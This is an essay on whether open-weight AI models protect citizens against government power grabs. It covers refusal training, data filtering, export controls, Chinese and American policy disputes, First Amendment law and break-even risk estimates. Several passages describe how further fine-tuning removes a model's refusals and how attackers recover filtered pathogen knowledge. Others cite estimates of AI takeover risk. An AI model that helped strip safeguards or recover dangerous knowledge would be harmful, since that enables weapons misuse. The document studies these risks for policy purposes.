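Researchers are trying to build open models that stay safe after release. The most common method is training a model to refuse harmful requests, and some developers do it much better than others. Reflection AI tested 13 open models on 398 high-risk biology requests. Beam refused 64.6% of them and Meta's Muse Glimmer 77.1%, while all but one of the others refused fewer than 36%. Refusals stop a careless or impulsive user, but not someone who downloads a version of the model without them. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them slow and expensive.

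Filtering the training data aims to keep a model from learning dangerous techniques at all, but the results are mixed. Wallace and colleagues roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on all of it. Casper and colleagues describe other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced dangerous biological knowledge. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

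They think filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of technical knowledge. It does little to change a model's general tendencies, such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. It may be least useful against hacking, because finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to exploit it or fix it.

Attackers can also recover knowledge that developers filtered out of a model's training data. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests on models trained on DNA and protein sequences rather than ordinary text. Their developers had left out data on dangerous pathogens, but researchers found that some harmful knowledge could persist in the models and that common techniques could recover it. An attacker can also give a filtered language model the missing documents to read, as a journalist can with a censored one,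 though it helps if the attacker already knows which documents matter.

Amodei mentions a newer approach, modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the research company AE Studio. It is meant to confine dangerous knowledge to separate parts of a model, so that a developer can omit them from the version it publishes. He calls such methods potentially promising but gives no results, and it is not yet known how well they would withstand an attacker with money and time.

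If modular training worked, a developer could publish the parts of a model that help with law, translation and political strategy and withhold the parts that help with weapons. This would come much closer than today's open releases to Forethought's plan for sharing each ability differently. A journalist or an opposition party would lose almost nothing. But the developer would still have the complete model, and a government could demand it. Officials would then have the exclusive access to hacking and weapons development abilities that open release was supposed to end.

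## Whether governments can cut off the supply of open models

A government that fears misuse or fears its own citizens can try to stop open models from reaching people. It cannot erase the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. But a hedge that has to last for decades also needs new models, computers to run them on, and developers who are willing and free to publish.

### What a government can stop

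| Target | What officials can do | What people would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on private disks | Make possession a crime and search computers one at a time | Most of the copies |
| Download sites | Order sites to delete the files and block foreign ones | Copies passed between friends or over file-sharing networks |
| Cloud hosting | Make companies liable for running the model | Hosts abroad, and models that fit on their own machines |
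| Commercial use | Fine businesses or refuse them contracts | Private use |
| New releases | Forbid developers to publish, or require a licence | Releases from other countries |
| Hardware sales | Restrict or register sales of AI chips | The machines they already own |

A ban on hosting would restrict access to large models more than to small ones. The 16.8-gigabyte version of Qwen that Willison ran takes about 22 minutes to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second, and it fits on a cheap memory stick. Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours on the same connection, and almost nobody could run it at home. A government that shut down the hosts would therefore cut most citizens off from the strongest open models but leave them the small ones.

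Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban on dangerous models would work better than its critics think. Bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face, or run them on servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could cover all of these companies. The article compares this to gun bans, which governments impose even though criminals break the law.

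This underestimates how easily people can share files without Hugging Face, but a ban would certainly deter casual users, and most of the people the hedge is meant for are casual users. A newspaper's lawyers will tell its reporters to delete an illegal model, while a criminal gang may accept the risk of using one.

### How quickly an old copy loses value

If new open models stopped coming out, people would be left with the ones they already had. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptical observers rated Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. That put it roughly six months behind at release, and the gap would grow as closed models improved.

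The table shows how far ahead the best closed model would be if a cut-off began when open models were six months behind. It uses the earlier arithmetic for capability lags.

| Time since the cut-off | Ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 4.8 times | 23 times | 512 times |

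In the middle column, an open model that can manage a ten-hour hacking job at the start is still limited to ten-hour jobs a year later, while the best closed model goes from 28-hour jobs to jobs of about 226 hours. In contests such as defending a network, a frozen model could lose most of its value within a year, and sooner if progress is as fast as METR's study of Anthropic suggests.

A model loses very little usefulness with age on threshold tasks, which require only a certain level of capability. The computer running it will probably wear out before the model stops being useful. For example, a model that can sort leaked files in 2026 can still sort them in 2030, as long as its user supplies any new laws or news it needs.

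Volunteers can also keep improving an old model by fine-tuning it, or by distilling closed models that are still on sale. That would slow the decline, but nobody has tested how well it works without a steady supply of new open models to start from.

### The American dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) writes that the Trump administration was reportedly considering two measures. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Sharma also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

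Much of the complaint was commercial. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called Chinese distillation of American models a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren wrote on 24 July 2026 that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American frontier models. Citizens could therefore lose much of the supply of open models through an ordinary trade dispute, even if no one was planning a power grab.

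The industry replied the same day with a letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). James (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that none of the 25 initial signers sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them.

The list of signers roughly doubled within a day and had 77 names by the following Tuesday, 28 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend. The list had 235 signers, including Amazon, by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described the campaign in *Open letters about AI development*. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270. Anthropic never signed, and Amodei published his own reply instead.

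The signers asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to compute. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique, while accepting targeted rules against unlawful copying. Their reasons were competition, lower prices, better security, and customers' control over their own data. They did not mention protecting citizens from the government. One of the signers was Palantir, a major supplier of software to the military and the police.

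This lobby is useful to civil libertarians because Nvidia and Microsoft have far more influence in Washington than civil libertarians do. But Nvidia wants to sell chips and Microsoft wants to rent them out, so a government could satisfy most of the signers by licensing businesses to use open models while banning people from running them at home, as the journalist with the leaked files needs to do.

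No general ban had followed by early December. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Beijing Review, 21 October 2026) reported an objection from China's commerce ministry, but the latest Chinese models could still be downloaded in November. Sharma wrote in September that every restriction Congress had passed worked through government purchasing. For example, the defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

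The administration had started reviewing frontier models before release under an unpublished framework. In October, Conner (2026) called this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If the framework covers open models, officials could delay an American release without announcing a ban or defending one in court.

### What American law can reach

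In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open models. A ban could take several legal forms, each affecting a different part of the supply.

Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would mainly restrict what others may send it, such as American chips and software. That could slow work on its next model, but it would not by itself make it illegal for an American to download the current one.

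Sanctions go further because they can forbid Americans from doing any business with a company. But since 1988, Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to block the import of "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they stopped President Trump from banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Model weights might also count as informational materials, which would support Sharma's view that a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful".

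Congress has more freedom than the president to restrict open models. In 2024 it passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect data on 170 million American users. A model running on a disconnected laptop sends no data, so the government would need another reason to ban it, such as the risk of hacking or biological weapons.

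Export controls are designed to stop things from leaving a country, so the United States might be able to use them against American developers, but they are a poor tool against Chinese models. In January 2025, the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted models whose weights were already public. In May, the Trump administration began to rescind the rule, as Gomes recounts. Just Security argued against export controls on open models because they would probably be porous and harm innovation and American influence.

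*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work on open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The best one is just before publication. The government switched off Anthropic's closed models in June 2026 with one letter. If an American developer received a similar letter the week before an open release, it would probably postpone the release even if it expected to win in court, which would leave nobody outside the company with a copy of the model.

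An order to hosting companies would probably have the most immediate effect on ordinary users. A handful of American companies do most of the hosting, and they would obey within hours because they have a lot to lose. The order would also affect people in other countries who rent from those companies.

### Xi Jinping's endorsement and the October draft

Chinese developers publish most of the best open models, so the Chinese government could reduce the supply more than the US government could. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open models.

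Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks too much has been read into Xi's line about open source. Openness was the first of four views on AI that Xi presented, but the second was about making AI secure and controllable. The wording about open source also predates the current models and appeared in a 2017 government plan. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

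Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the report (CNAS, 2026).

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running restricted models on servers abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps. Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and the public could comment until 15 November.

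The draft has two tiers. It would forbid the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data, along with AI agents built for defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Other advanced models would need a licence. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, lists the thresholds. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

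- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

Kimi K3 exceeds the size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is under it but ranks in the top ten. The draft affects neither in practice, because it exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit, and Rong notes that it gets no exemption because it is closed.

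The exemption covers models that developers have already published. A successor to Kimi K3 would be above the thresholds and would not be exempt before its release. The draft addresses this with simplified licences for open-source exports, which *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic. The article also reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration for open release by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the consultation was open.

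The first effects were mild, but CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models, and that seems right. The government could already stop a release by privately pressuring a company. Under the new system, it would also know about each release in advance and have a formal way to refuse it. Even if licences are automatic at first, the ministry could later change the rules to make them discretionary.

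### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster considers several dangers that might make the Chinese government stop open releases. He takes the danger of hacking seriously, because foreign attackers could use Chinese models against China. He doubts that fear of dissidents would make the government stop the releases.

Webster's reasons are relevant to the whole case for wide access. To reach many people in China, a dissident has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. The models are also partly censored, and running the strongest ones at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Officials are therefore probably confident that open models do not threaten them. Webster adds that discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would endanger the government with or without AI.

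The Chinese government watches for threats to its rule more carefully than almost any other, and it has let companies publish near-frontier models for almost two years. That is fairly strong evidence that open models give citizens little protection in a well-organised autocracy. It is weaker evidence about countries with independent courts and newspapers, where a citizen can use what a model finds.

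If open models began to help Chinese dissidents, the Chinese government would have a reason to stop new releases. If it did, Americans and Indians would lose access to them too.

For now, China's other interests favour openness. Webster points out that free models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and made it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve every customer, so they benefit when users run the models on their own hardware. This reason would weaken if China got more chips.

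### Dependence on a few suppliers

Depending on Chinese developers has one advantage for Americans, since the US government can't order Moonshot to withdraw a model and the Chinese government has no obvious reason to do so at its request. People in most other countries also benefit from the rivalry between the two main suppliers of AI, the United States and China.

The two governments may not remain rivals on every issue. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. If a serious attack convinced both of them that open models were too dangerous, they could stop developers from releasing most new ones. That might reduce misuse, but it would also remove the hedge against power grabs in every country at once.

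Sharma compares open models with the telephone networks that the Chinese company Huawei sold to developing countries on cheap credit. American officials feared that Huawei would spy on the networks or switch them off. No confirmed case of spying through a Huawei backdoor has become public, but the countries remained dependent on Huawei. Congress has provided $4.98 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, and the work is not finished.

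Sharma acknowledges that weights differ in that users can copy them and keep them forever, but she thinks users still depend on the developer for the next release. This dependence is weak so far, since a ministry can switch to an American model within months. It will grow if engineers, software and chips all adapt to one family of Chinese models. The hardware also matters. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

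Developers can also cut off the supply without a government order, because they publish weights when it suits their business. Alibaba gives its Qwen models away partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since K3's release. Moonshot withheld K3's weights for eleven days and K3.1 Pro's for twelve. If its paid service became profitable enough, the company could keep the next model closed for six months or permanently.

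American companies could replace some of what China supplies. Sharma says most American developers treat open models as a side project, except Nvidia, which wants to sell chips. Amazon, Meta and Reflection have also published models since the summer. Still, losing the Chinese supply would leave users with somewhat less capable models at first, and with only a few developers to rely on. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem" for researchers.

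Users can hedge against losing a supplier. Sharma reports that the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese ones. A newsroom can similarly keep copies of models from several countries and replace them whenever better ones come out. This costs little, but the newsroom has to download the models before the supply stops.

### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a "right to compute" act. Under the act, state and local governments may restrict people's ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators, has since adopted a model bill for other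 states, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed a constitutional amendment to protect the same right.

Such a law could protect a Montanan from a county that banned home AI servers, or from a governor who wanted a register of everyone with a powerful graphics card. But federal law overrides state law, so it could not stop a ban by Congress. It also cannot make Nvidia sell chips or Moonshot publish model weights, and a later legislature can repeal it.

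The laws are therefore weakest against the government most able to monopolise AI. They would be more useful against an authoritarian governor or mayor, provided that judges enforced them.

### Whether publishing weights is free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech from both federal and state governments. Advocates of open models hope that it also protects model weights, as it has protected computer code.

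People who argue that the right to free speech protects open models rely mainly on a case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that the requirement violated his right to free speech. The court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government settled before the court ruled again. The opinion in *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, although an essay in Lawfare shows that other courts have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

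A third case suggests that First Amendment protection may do little to prevent a ban. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that the First Amendment applied to the code but still upheld an order to take it down, because the law regulated what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A government that banned a model for its ability to write cyberattacks would make the same argument.

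Weights also have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. Programmers write source code and read one another's, but nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading 2.8 trillion numbers. But another Lawfare essay argues that language models should count as pure speech because developers make them out of human expression. If judges accepted this argument, a ban would have to pass the strictest constitutional test.

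Most of the other analyses are less hopeful. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech objections to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, "quite weak", though its authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Yet they expect that restricting open release would count as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they publish, and courts are especially suspicious of such rules. This is a significant concession because Mark and Scher want tighter control of dangerous AI.

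Vagle proposes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, because nobody knows whether weights are speech, any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 case about film censors. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. These protections would stop officials from blocking a model by never answering the application, though they would not guarantee that the developer could publish it.

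Moonshot cannot rely on the First Amendment because it is a foreign company operating abroad, but its American users might be able to. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to write to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on Chinese models would raise a similar question about the right to receive information, if a court accepted that this right covers model weights.

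How quickly courts act may matter as much as how they finally rule. Bernstein sued in 1995 and waited four years for the panel's decision. Encryption software was still useful after four years, but an open model held back that long would be far behind the frontier by the time a court allowed its release. The TikTok cases of 2020 are more encouraging, because judges issued temporary orders before the main restrictions took effect. A developer who wanted to publish during a power grab would need a similar order within days, and officials would have to obey it.

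## Weighing open release against other safeguards

Open models can be worth having even if a government might later cut off the supply. But they have to reduce the risk of a power grab enough to justify the harm from misuse, and compare well with other ways of protecting people.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of officials in a country attempting a power grab in the next ten years, and that an attempt would succeed half the time. The risk of a successful power grab is then 2% × 50% = 1%.

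If wide access to AI cuts the success rate to 45%, the risk falls to 0.9%. But if misuse of the same models also raises the chance of an attempt to 2.2%, the risk is 2.2% × 45% = 0.99%, which cancels nearly all of that reduction.

Misuse of open models could encourage attempted power grabs, because frightened people accept emergency powers. In March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in one weekend. The legislature suspended basic rights, and police arrested more than 80,000 people over the next few years. President Nayib Bukele stayed very popular, and in 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

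Wide access reduces the risk only if attempts rise by a smaller factor than the success rate falls:

| Success rate with wide access (50% without it) | Rise in attempts that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 49% | 2% |
| 45% | 11% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 25% | 100% |

A small side effect can therefore cancel a small benefit. Wide access might also discourage attempts, because plotters who expect to fail may not try. If the chance of an attempt fell to 1.9%, the risk would be about 0.86%.

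Only the 50% success rate has much data behind it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. But most of those were in poorer countries, none involved advanced AI, and the count leaves out leaders who dismantled checks on their power gradually. The 2% chance of an attempt is a guess, and the true figure must differ greatly between Norway and Myanmar. The two effects of wide access are also guesses because nobody has measured them, and even their direction is in doubt. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that publishing weights gives more people a chance to misuse them, while keeping powerful AI in a few hands risks an extreme concentration of power.

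Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a fuller model of the choice. It adds up the benefits of a release policy, subtracts the harm, and then subtracts a one-time loss for consequences that nobody can reverse. Commey ran it with 2,048 combinations of assumptions and recorded which of four policies came out best:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
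| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model closed | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrow ranges and in 32.3% when he used wide ones.

In his baseline, Commey assumes no one-time loss from keeping a model closed, although he mentions "political capture" as one possible cause of such a loss. When he varied this loss, the closed policy was best in 25.8% of the combinations where the loss was lowest and 12.7% of those where it was highest. The danger of a power grab can therefore change which policy is best, but the model cannot be used to estimate how large that danger is.

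### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gives a more extreme version of the worry that misuse leads to state power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and he thinks this has been luck.

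Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could not keep this secret for long, and it could hardly remove all the glass and metal. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, people would accept constant surveillance, police raids and harsh punishments for owning the materials.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50%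 that lasts over a decade.

People's diverse motives matter because a few people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so the state would have to catch them while they were preparing an attack.

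Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

If open models turned out to be a black ball, wide access would create demand for the kind of state it is supposed to prevent, as Winner feared plutonium would. The state might also have to build its surveillance system before the danger appeared, since building it would take years and the warning might come only days ahead. Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use the system that way. As one precaution, he suggests designing the system so that it needs permission from several independent parties to operate.

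Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't judge whether the surveillance would be worthwhile overall. He lists narrower measures to try first, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-making machine.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that nobody had shown data in which individuals were becoming more destructive over time. He also thought that extreme, unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy, especially since one can imagine equally extreme cases of bad government. The lack of an upward trend is reassuring about existing weapons, but it is weak evidence about a technology that would depart from that pattern.

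*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The exact proportion matters a great deal. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a million, there would be about eight such people in the world instead of about 8,000, and most of the eight would lack the patience or skill to do it.

Another objection is that a dangerous technology may have an antidote. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could stop bioterrorism without surveillance, and argues that many people researching freely are more likely to find the antidote in time. A global surveillance state could hold back antidotes as well as dangerous technologies. But an antidote can arrive too late for many people, as the Covid-19 vaccines did for millions.

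Surveillance might even create more of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims into people who want to destroy everything. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but it is plausible that repression radicalises people. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance and identify the dangerous ones than rely on surveillance.

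If Bostrom is right, developers should not publish a model that lets almost anyone cause mass deaths. His argument does not justify withholding a model that translates leaflets or searches a leaked budget. It also does not show that whoever ran the surveillance he discusses could be trusted.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the harm from misuse in a June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Greenblatt compared a world where developers publish the weights of models with this ability to one where only closed models with good safeguards have it.

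His answer was about 100,000 extra deaths a year on average, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, so his total implies either an increase of about 0.33% or some allowance for deadlier pandemics. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent people would try. One commenter noted that terrorists already have cheap ways to do enormous damage and rarely use them.

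At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large.

He still thought that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of a larger AI catastrophe. He put the chance that AI systems would take control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by AI at perhaps 20%, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work, and they also show the public what AI can do. If open models reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000, they would offset a year's 100,000 deaths.

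No one can measure an effect this small, though it is easy to believe in. It could also be negative, since open models help outsiders make AI more powerful as well as safer. A commenter said that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt declined to campaign for release, which he described as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also said the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

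Greenblatt expected to oppose open release once models could speed up AI research by about 50%. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, the best closed models have probably passed that point. Open models a few months behind them may soon pass it too.

He mentions human coups only in passing, as something that public awareness of AI might help prevent. But we can apply the break-even example to his estimate, which comes to a million deaths over ten years. If wide access reduced one country's risk of a successful power grab by 0.1 percentage points, a power grab would have to be as bad as a billion deaths for wide access to break even.

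This comparison understates the benefit of open models in one respect, because a developer publishes the weights once and people everywhere can use them. If 100 countries each got the same protection, wide access would prevent 0.1 power grabs on average. To break even, each power grab prevented would then have to be as bad as 10 million deaths. A few regimes have been that bad, such as Mao's, whose Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but most coups have killed far fewer.

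The result depends mainly on how dangerous the model is. If publishing it caused 100 deaths a year instead of 100,000, the break-even figure would fall from 10 million deaths per power grab to 10,000. Open release is therefore much easier to defend as a hedge for models that give no serious help with weapons of mass destruction.

### Weights that nobody can recall and rulers whom nobody can remove

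A developer that waits can still publish later, which is a reason to hold back when the danger is unclear. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that because release is permanent, developers should weigh its costs and benefits each time instead of promising in advance to publish.

But a developer that waits to publish a model may lose the chance. A government that was seizing power could forbid the release or take over the company, just when citizens most needed access. People who compare safeguards in peaceful times can overlook this risk.

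An entrenched tyranny may also be impossible to reverse. Past dictatorships have often ended because soldiers stopped obeying. Portugal's lasted 48 years, until army officers rebelled in 1974. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the parliament. If AI replaced the soldiers, future tyrannies might last much longer. A tyranny in one country would still have foreign rivals, but Bostrom warns that a captured world government might have none, and could forbid the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

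A published model cannot be recalled but may do little harm, whereas a power grab may never happen but would certainly do harm if it succeeded. Developers can also decide about each model separately, publishing one that is useful to journalists and lawyers and holding back the next if it turns out to be good at designing pathogens. Citizens would then keep most of the benefit for private tasks, but they would lose ground in contests with a government that had the stronger model.

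### Sharing access among institutions

Other safeguards might spread control of AI without giving everyone every ability, but they would need to keep working under a government that had stopped obeying the law. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson calls a head of state's gradual removal of checks an "executive coup". A safeguard that needs officials' cooperation may work early in such a coup and fail later.

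One option is to give legislatures, courts and opposition parties their own access to frontier models. Forethought recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A parliament with its own budget, staff and chips could check a ministry's claims or look for loopholes in an emergency decree.

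In the break-even example, this could cut the success rate of a power grab without giving criminals the model. It could also help in contests where open weights do not, because a court or parliament can afford many chips. But every extra institution with a copy of the weights is another place someone could steal them from.

Shared access through a company's service would not survive a lawless government, which could order the company to cut off the opposition. An institution that held the weights on its own computers would keep access until police seized the machines. Copies abroad would last longer. Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in Luxembourg, under protections similar to an embassy's, so the state can keep functioning if it loses control of its territory. A parliament could back up a model abroad in the same way, if its members could still reach the server.

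The rules would also have to name who gets access. In Hungary, the governing party had two-thirds of the seats, so access for the legislature as a whole would mostly have helped the government. Opposition parties would need a separate right to access, and so would parties formed after lawmakers wrote the rules.

### Releasing models in tiers or after a delay

Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. Developers can publish a "green" model if the risk is acceptable even after users remove its safeguards, but should release a "yellow" one in stages or only to vetted users, and hold back a "red" one. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers could use it through a service, and Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

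*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would let developers publish a model only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) keeps open weights for its two lower tiers of models but rules them out for frontier models.

A delay helps if defenders finish their work before attackers get a similar model and before the developer publishes this one. Commey gives the chance of this as

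μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is how many times a year defenders could typically complete the work, λ is the same rate for attackers obtaining a substitute, and τ is the length of the delay in years. Commey's baseline assumes that defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. A five-month delay then works 55% of the time.

Real defenders may be much slower. Seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's ledger showed fixes for about 4% of the flaws it listed. At that pace, a five-month delay would have less than a 3% chance of working. The ledger probably undercounts fixes, but even at five times the pace, the chance would be only about 11%.

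Delaying open release also weakens the hedge. If open models are six months behind closed ones and developers wait another five months to release them, the lag becomes 11 months. If ability doubles every four months, the best closed model would then be 6.7 times as capable as the best open one, instead of 2.8 times.

If a government ignored the law, models that developers had already published would remain available, but those still awaiting release might never be published. Much therefore depends on who assigns the tiers. If a ministry does, a president can have every useful model classified as dangerous, whereas developers would be judging their own products. Gomes adds that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised sources, citing a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

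### Publicly owned models

A public body could build a model that served citizens instead of shareholders, but how much this protected them would depend on who controlled the body. A single national project run by the executive would make a power grab easier, since a president would have the best model and most of the chips without pressuring any company. In a discussion of Forethought's report, one commenter guessed that merging AI development into one project would raise the risk of a human takeover but lower the risk of AI escaping human control.

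Another commenter suggested putting the most powerful AI under United Nations control. No president acting alone could then change its instructions, but its data centre would have to be in some country, whose government could seize it or cut off its electricity.

Universities are safer owners than ministries if the government respects their independence, but a government can quickly take that independence away from a public institution. At the end of December 2015, about two months after winning an election, Poland's governing party pushed a law through parliament that let the treasury minister appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. A government could take the same power over a public AI laboratory and then change how the laboratory trains its next model.

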